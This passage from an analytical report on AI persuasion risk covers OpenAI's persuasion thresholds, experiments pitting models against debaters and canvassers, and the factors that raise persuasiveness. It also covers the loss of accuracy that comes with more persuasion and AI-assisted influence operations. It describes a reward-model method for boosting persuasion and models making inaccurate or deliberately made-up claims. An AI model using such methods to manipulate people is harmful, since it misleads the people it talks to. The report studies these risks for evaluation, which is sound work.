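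OpenAI treated all its scores as lower bounds because better instructions or further training might bring out more ability. It added that talking to a model repeatedly for weeks or months might affect people in ways its tests would not detect. It concluded that o1's writing was about as persuasive as people's but that the model did not outperform top human writers, and so had not reached the high threshold.

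### Deep research and the API

In February 2025, concern about persuasion briefly appeared to have limited a model's release even without a high rating. OpenAI offered deep research, which searches the web and writes long reports, in ChatGPT but not through its API, which lets other companies build a model into their own software. In its paper on the model, OpenAI originally wrote that it was deploying the model only in ChatGPT "while we work to reconsider our approach to persuasion", as quoted in All Global News' *Why OpenAI Isn't Releasing Deep Research via API*.

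OpenAI then told reporters that the wording was incorrect and that its persuasion research was unrelated to its decision about the API, according to TechCrunch's *Why OpenAI isn't bringing deep research to its API just yet*. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reports that OpenAI later made deep research models available through the API. The episode is therefore poor evidence that concern about persuasion ever kept an OpenAI product off the market.

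The system card is more informative about how OpenAI's thinking was changing. The company argued that deep research was a poor tool for mass persuasion because it was slow, used a lot of computing power and allowed each user few requests. Someone planning a campaign would prefer a cheaper, faster and less wordy model. OpenAI also wrote that the real risk depends on how people personalise and distribute content and how often the audience sees it.

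### Debaters, canvassers and AI

In June 2026, a year after OpenAI abandoned its levels, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues released a much larger comparison with people, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The paper reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, and the researchers have since added a follow-up survey. Several of them work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

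The first three experiments followed the usual design. Participants gave ratings from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, and a control group chatted about something neutral. The other participants exchanged text messages with either a person or an AI model that argued for a British policy proposal, and the researchers did not tell them which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Each persuader, human or AI, talked to a member of the public, so no debater argued against a model.

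The models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, moved opinion by about 13 points on average. The human persuaders came from several groups.

| Persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people from an online panel | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the best tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
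| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes, topics a week ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours or so with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The tournament began with 1,154 people and ran for four rounds. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics they expected to argue best. The tournament's top performers and the debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, and it was larger when they did better relative to the AI.

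During the coaching, debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. Afterward, they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which was not statistically distinguishable from no change (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5).

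The researchers had more success when they restricted the AI. Without restrictions, it answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The amount of information seems to account for most of the AI's advantage, and the number of checkable claims predicted how persuasive both humans and models were.

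In the fourth experiment, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per participant and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI increased both the share of people who gave anything and the average gift among those who did.

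Most of these effects did not last. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated the policy proposals, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

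Hackenburg and colleagues list further reasons for caution. Their participants had volunteered for paid surveys, and people who would avoid conversations like those in the study may react differently. All persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to, so the result may not extend to friends or family doctors. Salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better than the groups in the study, and people in general might do better face to face. Giving up to £1 is also a smaller decision than voting.

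### Where these results would fall on the 2023 scale

The results clearly meet OpenAI's medium level. One of OpenAI's examples for that level was a conversation with a randomly assigned person. The ordinary panel members in the study closely resemble such a person, and the AI was more than twice as persuasive as they were.

Whether the results reach the high level depends on how that level is interpreted. Taken literally, a country-wide change agent is someone like the leader of a national movement, who succeeds through reputation, organisation and access to the media as well as argument. A 14-minute chat does not test the first three, and a shift that falls to two points within months does not seem large enough to count as country-wide change. On this reading, the study does not show a high capability, and it is hard to imagine a laboratory experiment that could.

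OpenAI seems to have read the level less literally. When it explained why o1 fell short of high, it noted that the model did not outperform top human writers. If a model has to beat the best people at their own craft, current models are at least close. None of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders in the first two experiments exceeded the AI's average. Each estimate is weak evidence about that person, since most persuaders held fewer than 20 conversations in an experiment, but each expert group as a whole clearly did worse than the AI. It is still unclear whether debaters and canvassers typing to strangers represent the best human persuasion.

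On this second reading, OpenAI would have had to withhold such a model until safeguards lowered its risk rating to medium. Two reasonable readings of the same sentence therefore lead to opposite release decisions, which is a serious defect in a threshold.

These results are far from the critical level, which requires a model to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. Among participants who at first opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking with the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking with a person. This is a large effect, but about half of the opponents who talked with the AI still did not support the proposal. Participants were also not asked to act against their natural interest. The closest case was giving away part of a small bonus, and most donors presumably thought the cause was good.

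### Which human to compare with

The AI's lead in these experiments ranged from about eight points to zero, depending on who the humans were and whether the AI had to write at human speed. A developer could therefore make the same model look superhuman or ordinary by choosing a different baseline. OpenAI's system cards first compared models with professional writers and later with Reddit users, then included no human comparison for GPT-4.5, so the ratings are not directly comparable across the cards.

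Elite debaters were almost twice as persuasive as ordinary people. It is unclear how much of this difference came from pay, because the better-paid groups were also more skilled or had more time to prepare. The canvassers earned by far the highest hourly rate but did no better than the tournament's top performers. Extra preparation helped little, and its effect is easier to judge because the same debaters took part before and after coaching.

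The sensible baseline depends on the harm. A romance scammer would otherwise hire low-paid workers, so a model that matches an ordinary person is already useful. A government can afford the best campaigners, so a model that beats only ordinary people would save it money but not give it a new ability. Comparison with experts therefore matters mostly for wealthy actors, and comparison with ordinary workers matters for everyone else.

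A risk assessment should test the model at full speed because a real user would not slow it down, though it may seem fairer to have people and models write at the same pace. Hackenburg and colleagues needed that equal-pace condition to find out why the AI was winning. The people in a risk assessment should also have their usual tools. In the study, they could not paste text or begin typing while the other person wrote. A campaign worker with a file of prepared paragraphs might close part of the gap.

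### Relative skill and actual harm

A comparison with people also doesn't show how large the effect is. If a person shifts opinion on some topic by half a point and a model shifts it by one point, the model is twice as persuasive but almost certainly harmless. On another topic, both might shift opinion by 20 points, in which case the model would have no advantage even though its operator could do a great deal of damage. In the donation experiment, an AI three times as effective as professionals brought in about 15 pence more per person.

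A human baseline is still useful, because a shift of 13 points is hard to interpret without some idea of what people achieve in the same setting. It also shows when a model could replace human labour. It does not show how many people the model would reach, what the model would argue for or whether people would hear the same message again, all of which affect harm. Repetition is especially important because the effects fade, and Hackenburg and colleagues name repeated conversations as a question for future research.

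### Cheap output and skilled output

OpenAI's own argument suggests that cost may matter more than skill. At £140 an hour, a canvasser who holds 14-minute conversations without a break costs about £33 per conversation. If a model cost 33 pence per conversation and were half as persuasive, it could hold a hundred times as many conversations for the same money and produce fifty times the total shift in opinion. The canvassers' pay in the study was probably generous, but a lower wage would not change the conclusion much.

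This calculation assumes that people will talk to the model for free. The study paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for 14 minutes. If a campaign had to pay people the same rate, a conversation would cost about £36 with a canvasser and just over £3 with the model. The model's advantage would fall from fifty times to about six. Once persuasion is cheap, getting people's attention becomes the main expense. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise caution that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness for influencing a mass audience.

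Even so, a sixfold advantage for a model half as good as a professional is a reason to doubt that a threshold should depend on beating the best human. OpenAI described its medium level as a large and very cheap workforce of moderate skill, which fits this case. Yet the company allowed release at that level and would have blocked it only at high. Its remarks on deep research gave more weight to cost, but as a reason for reassurance. A developer can change prices and usage limits after a test, so it could make mass persuasion much easier without changing the model's persuasiveness score.

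## Whether larger and further-trained models persuade better

A developer that tracks persuasion wants to predict how persuasive its next model will be. Persuasiveness may rise with model size, as performance on many other tasks does. It also has at least four other possible sources. *Post-training* follows a model's initial training on text and shapes how it behaves. *Prompting* means giving the model instructions, and *personalisation* means giving it information about the person it is trying to persuade. A *conversation* may also persuade better than a single message, because the model can respond to what the person says.

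Who can obtain a persuasive model depends partly on what contributes most to its persuasiveness. Only a few wealthy companies can train the largest models, but anyone can write a prompt.

### Size and single messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models. Twenty-two were open models, whose weights anyone can download, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). The researchers post-trained all 22 on the same 10,000 examples of following instructions, so that differences between them would come mainly from size. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose developers have not disclosed their sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

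Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten US political issues, such as abolishing the electoral college. In April and May 2024, 25,982 American adults each gave their opinion on one of these issues. Some first read a message by a model, others read one by a human researcher, and a control group read nothing. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points.

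Persuasiveness rose with the natural logarithm of size:

gain in points ≈ 1.26 × ln(new size ÷ old size)

Doubling a model's size therefore adds 1.26 × 0.69 ≈ 0.9 points, and a tenfold increase adds 1.26 × 2.30 ≈ 2.9 points (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 4.3). Going from 70 to 700 billion parameters adds the same 2.9 points as going from 7 to 70 billion, but takes ten times as many additional parameters. Returns diminish in the sense that each extra parameter adds less than the one before.

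A logarithmic curve has no ceiling, though. It predicts that models a hundred times larger would be almost six points more persuasive, a gain about as large as the whole effect of an average model in the study. Whether progress stops depends on the shape of the curve, so the researchers also tried four others. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, which flattens out at the top. It predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than a model with 300 billion, and that one with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive. A power law predicts a gain of as much as five points.

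The data only weakly favour the flatter curve. Its average prediction error was 1.40, compared with 1.47 for the logarithmic curve and 1.51 for the power law. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. An earlier version of the paper, *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024), reported a law and an "imminent ceiling". The published version dropped the word "law" and described the ceiling as a possibility.

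The researchers also tried to explain why larger models did better. They scored each message from 0 to 3 on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the model's assigned side. Models with an average score of 2 or less did not measurably persuade readers. This isn't surprising, since a message that argues for the wrong side may move readers away from the assigned position. Length, readability, and moral or emotional language did not predict which models persuaded better.

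Once the researchers adjusted for this score, the association between size and persuasiveness shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant. Coherent, on-topic writing could therefore explain all of the measurable gain from size. The researchers caution that the real cause could be something else that improves along with coherence. If coherence is the cause, larger models have little left to gain in short political messages, because the two commercial models already had perfect scores in 2024. Qwen1.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, was not significantly less persuasive than either of them.

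The topic affected persuasion almost as much as a tenfold change in model size. For an average-sized model, the effect had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across issues, and messages about veterans' healthcare persuaded people much more than messages about affirmative action.

### Five sources compared in conversation

Short messages may not show what a larger model can do, since 200 words leave little room to use knowledge or answer objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied conversations instead in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average.

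The experiments tested all five sources. In the table, the starting effect is how far the model moved opinion without the change in question.

| Source | Change | Starting effect (points) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Ten times the computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open models | A second model picks the most persuasive reply | 7.3 | 2.3 |
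| Post-training for persuasion, commercial models | The same method | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Prompting | Instruction to use facts and evidence instead of "Be as persuasive as you can" | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Personalisation | Information about the participant | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| Conversation | Conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message by it | 6.9 | 3.6 |

The study measured the gain from size per tenfold increase in computing power, which depends on the amount of training text as well as the number of parameters, so the gain is not directly comparable with the 2.9 points for single messages. Among open models with identical post-training, the gain was slightly higher, at 1.8 points, the figure quoted in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Among commercial models it was 0.3 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9, so the study found no reliable relation between scale and persuasiveness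 among the models people are most likely to use.

By outside estimates, xAI's Grok-3 took about twelve times as much computing power to train as GPT-4o. Grok-3 moved opinion by 9.1 points, compared with 11.8 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and 8.6 for the August 2024 version. The researchers believe the two GPT-4o versions are the same size. In a direct comparison, the newer version moved opinion 3.5 points more than the older one, slightly above the 3.2 points that the researchers' curve predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing power. OpenAI's post-training is not public, so the researchers cannot tell which change to GPT-4o caused the difference.

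The evidence on conversation is less consistent. GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, and GPT-4.5 was also more persuasive in conversation. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found in two American studies that neither interactive nor personalised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A small experiment can easily miss a three-point difference, which may explain part of the disagreement. A nine-minute conversation also contains much more text than a 200-word message, so some of its advantage may come from the amount of argument rather than the exchange itself.

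### How post-training for persuasion works

Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive. The simpler one was to train open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added 0.3 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. One possible reason is that some conversations succeed because the participant is easy to persuade, and a model learns nothing useful from copying those.

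The more successful method used a *reward model*, a second model that scores replies. To build it, the researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved. It learned to predict, from the conversation so far, how much a possible reply would change the person's mind. The persuading model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn of a new conversation, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

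This method leaves the persuading model unchanged and uses the reward model to choose among its replies. This may explain why open models gained 2.3 points and commercial ones only 0.6. The researchers suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. For instance, if all twelve candidates would shift opinion by between 9.5 and 10.5 points, picking the best one gains less than one point over the average.

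The 2025 preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that the method raised the persuasive effect of even a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion parameters), from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers consider the gain a lower bound, because the reward model chose only between replies to the same prompt and might have done better with a wider choice.

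### Persuasion by number of claims

In the *Science* study, the researchers randomly assigned one of eight persuasion strategies to each conversation. The instruction to present facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Two methods with a good reputation in political psychology did worse than the basic prompt. One was moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, and the other was deep canvassing, which relies on listening and personal experience.

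The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they called *information density*. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade better, and each additional claim corresponded to about 0.3 points more persuasion. Across all the conditions in the three experiments, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect, and 75% among commercial models.

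A prompt that asks for facts may also change other things, such as tone, so this correlation doesn't prove that claims cause persuasion. The 2026 comparison with debaters and canvassers is stronger evidence. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and message length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its effect fell by 4.2 points. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell only about half as much.

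The limit changed speed, length and the number of claims together, so it does not isolate the effect of the claims either. But when the researchers analyzed the number of claims and the number of words together, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. They offer three possible explanations: each claim may persuade a little, more claims may raise the chance of including one that matters to the listener, or people may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

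When the AI made 25 fewer claims, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim, compared with 0.3 in the earlier study. The two studies differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but the figures suggest that claims have diminishing returns too. A model that already makes 37 claims in 14 minutes may not become much more persuasive by making 60.

Facts also persuaded people in experiments run during real election campaigns. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the top two candidates in the 2024 US presidential election or the 2025 Canadian or Polish election. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than researchers typically observe from video advertisements. Evidence about policy persuaded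 people more than arguments about a candidate's personality, according to a summary by Nature Asia (2025). Nature Asia also points out that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in an actual campaign could differ.

### The cost in accuracy

In the *Science* study, a model with web access judged 81% of the persuaders' claims accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate.

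| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model, open models | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Training on persuasive conversations, open models | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Instruction to make up information, Llama 3.1 405B | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The instruction to use facts caused one of the largest drops in accuracy. With it, 62% of the claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. For GPT-4.5, accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

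The last row of the table suggests that these models did not persuade people by lying. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to make up information, it made more false claims than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, inaccurate claims also gave no extra advantage once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The errors therefore look like a by-product of making many claims quickly. A model probably starts with the facts it can state most reliably, and a demand for 25 pushes it towards less reliable ones.

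Listeners do little to discourage false claims. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones, and participants felt they had learned just as much from them. Training a model on whether it convinces people would therefore not reward accuracy.

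The loss is not inevitable, however. Some of the models in the 2026 study made more accurate claims than the human persuaders did, while others were far less accurate. In the conspiracy experiments, an instruction to use only accurate claims barely weakened GPT-4o's arguments against the theories but greatly weakened its arguments for them. How much persuasiveness a model loses by staying accurate thus seems to depend on whether good evidence exists for its position. Lin and colleagues similarly found that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. In a commentary quoted by Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai attribute such uneven errors to imbalances in what the models "know", and note that they can occur even under instructions to be truthful.

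### Why studies of personalisation disagree

Many people worry that an AI could use personal data to find the argument that works best on each individual. The best-known evidence for this comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), in which Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paired participants with either a stranger or GPT-4 for short live debates. In some debates, the persuader received personal information about the other side. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the final version, with 900 participants, in 2025. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than a human without it in 64.4% of cases, excluding ties, and that the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher.

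Both figures express the same result. A 64.4% chance of doing better corresponds to odds of 64.4 to 35.6, or 1.81 to 1, which is 81% higher than even odds. The 64.4% is not the share of opponents whose minds GPT-4 changed, and it doesn't measure how far opinions moved.

Other studies found much less. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 use data about each reader to write a message for that person. These messages were persuasive, but not more so than generic ones by a statistically significant margin. The *Science* study tested three ways of giving models information about participants, including a reward model trained on their age, gender, politics and stated reasons for their views. Personalization added 0.4 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 0.6), and no method added more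 than one point. Some other studies found effects of about 3 points, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages tailored to a reader's psychological profile did significantly better than generic ones.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compares. The 81% figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it, so it combines the advantage of the model with the advantage of the data. *Successive Training Stages* calls personalisation "a decisive factor" based on this figure, but showing that would require comparing GPT-4 with and without the data. In the working paper, GPT-4 without the data also did better than humans, though not significantly (p = 0.31). Although only the result with the data was significant, that doesn't show that the two results differ significantly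 from each other.

Small studies also have trouble detecting small effects. Suppose changes in opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the hypothetical study of car-free city centres. An experiment would then need about 34,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 points. Most experiments are far smaller, so they will usually miss an effect of this size, and the few that detect one will tend to overestimate it.

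People reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so a model without any personal data can still respond to their objections. Data collected beforehand may therefore add little in a conversation and more in an advertisement or email, where the model gets no reply. However, Hackenburg and Margetts tested single messages and found no clear gain from personal data there either, so this can explain at most some of the differences. The kind of data probably also matters, since a psychological profile may be more useful for choosing an argument than someone's age and party.

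The large *Science* study deserves the most weight on policy questions because it compared the same models with and without personal data and could measure small effects precisely. Personalisation seems to help on these questions, but less than telling the model to use facts. This does not settle how much personal data would help a fraudster, who might need to know which bank someone uses or which relative to impersonate.

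### Predicting persuasiveness from general capability

The computing power used to train a new model only roughly predicts how persuasive it will be. A tenfold increase corresponds to a gain of less than two points in conversation, while one update to GPT-4o brought a gain of 3.5. OpenAI would have missed that change if it had tested persuasion only when it trained a bigger model. Developers therefore need to repeat persuasion tests after major changes in post-training, even if the model stays the same size.

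Size and computing power are imperfect measures of general capability, though. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o may also have been better than its predecessor at reasoning or recalling facts, in which case general capability could predict persuasiveness better than size does. None of these studies tests this by comparing persuasiveness with a broad measure of capability across many models. The results on coherence suggest that persuasion requires a certain level of general ability, above which ability and persuasiveness are much less closely related.

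The meta-analysis by Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, also suggests that persuasiveness depends heavily on circumstances. On average, it found no significant difference between models and people (g = 0.02, a gap of 0.02 standard deviations, or 0.4 points if the standard deviation is 20). The choice of model, the design of the conversation and the topic together explained 82% of the variation between studies, but with so few studies, a few factors can account for most of the variation by chance. The average is also dated, because it combines older models and single messages, and the 2026 experiments found a clear advantage for AI over people in conversation.

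Those newer experiments conflict on the trend. The AI models in the 2026 comparison with debaters, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinion by about 13 points when they followed the instruction to use information. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had averaged 11.8 points across a range of prompts. The topics and conversation lengths differed, but this hardly looks like rapid growth. In the conspiracy experiments, however, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in a theory by 23 points and GPT-4o by 12. Perhaps newer models improve most on subjects where people have rarely heard a detailed argument, though a difference between developers could also explain the gap.

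*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on two American issues, the federal minimum wage and university tuition fees for undocumented students, and found that some models persuaded better than others. Instructing the models to provide facts had a significant effect, but the effect varied by model. A prompt that makes one model most persuasive may therefore understate another's ability, so evaluators have to try several prompts.

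Estimates also depend on whether evaluators combine the sources of persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, post-training and personalisation in the *Science* study would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 in an average condition, and by about 26 points among participants who initially disagreed. A model using this combination made 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. A malicious user would presumably use every method available, so 15.9 points is a better estimate of what such a user could have achieved in 2025 than the score of a model as sold. Almost all of this evidence concerns political opinions in the US and Britain, so it may be a poor guide to how well a model could sell a fake investment.

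### What small open models change

If an 8-billion-parameter model can persuade as well as GPT-4o, safeguards at the leading companies will not stop a determined user, because such a model can run on a laptop, where no company can monitor it. In the University of Oxford press release *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg said that fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as massive proprietary ones.

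The experiment supports a somewhat weaker claim. Fine-tuning the open models on persuasive conversations had almost no effect. The gain came from the reward model, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service. The small model therefore depended on a large proprietary one to choose its responses, and OpenAI could in principle have noticed and stopped this. An open model might also work as the reward model, but the study did not test one. The study also compared the small model with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the small model remained almost three points behind the March 2025 version.

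The training data would also cost about £100,000 in payments to participants, for 56,283 nine-minute conversations at £12 an hour. A government or a large political campaign could easily afford this, but a small group of fraudsters might not bother, especially since instructing the model to use facts produced about the same average gain for free. For many users, the simplest way to get a more persuasive model is probably to download a better open model and prompt it well.

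Open models weaken the case for holding back a new commercial model because of its persuasiveness. If a malicious user can already move opinion by 9 points with a small open model, a commercial model that moves it by 12 adds only 3 points. Google DeepMind's framework allows for this kind of reasoning, which depends on the gap staying small. The conspiracy experiments suggest, however, that the newest commercial models may be well ahead on some subjects. A developer could measure the gap by testing its new model and the best open one with the same participants, using each model's best prompt.

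## Whether content or distribution limits influence operations

In the experiments where models moved opinion by ten points or more, researchers paid participants to read a message or hold a conversation. People running an influence operation have to find their own audience, usually through accounts that hide who controls them. How much a more persuasive model would help them depends on how well they can reach that audience.

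### The steps as a product

Operators have to produce content, run credible accounts, reach people, hold their attention, change their minds and make the change last. A rough model multiplies these six factors:

lasting changes = posts × share that stays online × people reached per post × share who read × share of readers persuaded × share who stay persuaded

The table follows a hypothetical campaign whose accounts have almost no followers.

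| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Produce content | Operators write 10,000 posts | 10,000 posts |
| Run credible accounts | Platforms remove half of them | 5,000 posts |
| Reach people | Two real people see each post | 10,000 people |
| Hold attention | One in ten reads it | 1,000 readers |
| Change minds | One reader in fifty changes their mind | 20 people |
| Make it last | One in five still thinks so months later | 4 people |

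Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results.

| Change to the campaign | People persuaded lastingly |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Text twice as persuasive | 8 |
| Ten times as many posts | 40 |
| Text that persuades every reader | 200 |
| Same text, but 2,000 people see each post | 4,000 |

Doubling any factor doubles the total, but the total will still be small if it started out tiny. Reach has much more room to grow than persuasiveness does. Even a text that persuaded every reader, which is impossible, would win over only 200 people in this example.

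The model leaves out how the steps affect each other. If the same accounts posted ten times as much, each post would probably get fewer views, and the platform might remove the accounts. But a more persuasive post may reach more people because readers share it.

### What the Breakout Scale measures

OpenAI bans accounts that use ChatGPT for influence operations and publishes reports on some of these operations. It rates their impact from 1 to 6 on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. Ben Nimmo, who now investigates such operations for OpenAI, devised the scale.

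The examples below come from four OpenAI publications from 2026: *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* and *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October).

| Category | How far the material spread | Examples from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no breakout | "Tech and Tariffs", Chinese cartoons and comments against US policy |
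| 2 | Several platforms without breakout, or several communities on one platform | – |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | "Fish Food", linked to the Russian network Rybar; a fake Russian think tank, the International Burke Institute |
| 4 | Mainstream media | "Trolling Stone" in Argentina; "No Bell" in Africa; "Bogus Bylines", an Iranian operation |
| 5 | Public comment by politicians or celebrities | "Dark Clark", a Russian operation in Latin America |
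| 6 | A change of policy, other concrete action or a call for violence | None |

A higher category does not necessarily mean a larger audience. Rybar's main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, yet Fish Food stayed in Category 3 because OpenAI saw no mainstream news outlet pick up its content. Trolling Stone defended an alleged cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but it reached the low end of Category 4 because regional news sites ran some of its articles.

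The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. An article on a news site counts as a breakout even if its readers reject it. The ratings measure reach and provide almost no information about the last two of the six steps.

### What gave operations their reach

The most direct comparison comes from Fish Food. An operator used a single prompt to generate seven tweets, and six X accounts posted six of them. OpenAI found that the most-viewed tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that follower counts were the more likely reason for the gap, since ChatGPT had produced all the tweets together.

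This comparison is close to a natural experiment, though the tweets had different wording and follower counts do not fully explain the gap in views. The first account had about 700 times as many followers but more than 2,600 times as many views. Still, it is hard to believe that better wording would have brought an account with 827 followers anywhere near 150,000 views.

Other operations produced plenty of content but reached almost no audience. One ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement recorded that a unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of the posts, or 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. The operators had an incentive to report success to their superiors, so the true figure is unlikely to be much higher. A related campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi posted videos on YouTube, none of which had more than four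 views when OpenAI checked. The user reported that platforms took down almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

Reach also varies a lot within one channel. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian operation, "Stop News", whose TikTok channel used an AI newsreader. The channel's 56 videos had between 87 and 63,300 views each. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone reshared the operation's YouTube videos or that the media cited them, so even a widely viewed clip may not spread beyond the channel that posted it.

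The operations with the highest ratings relied on someone else's audience. In the Dark Clark operation, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), Russian operatives said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru. They tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report about it led a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament to suggest barring entry to people who profess support for Bandera.

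The same operation set up a research centre whose local employees apparently did not know they worked for Russians. They interviewed experts and wrote reports in good faith, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a small part of the work. Writing a letter to a school does not require an advanced model. However, some of this account rests on the operators' own reports, which may be unreliable because they also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could falsely take credit for.

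AI played a larger role in the Bogus Bylines operation. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, which Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* describes as small to medium-sized, published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles. The operation's social media comments did much worse, and OpenAI put them in Category 2, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Bans Russia and Iran-Linked Accounts Over Secret Influence Operations*.

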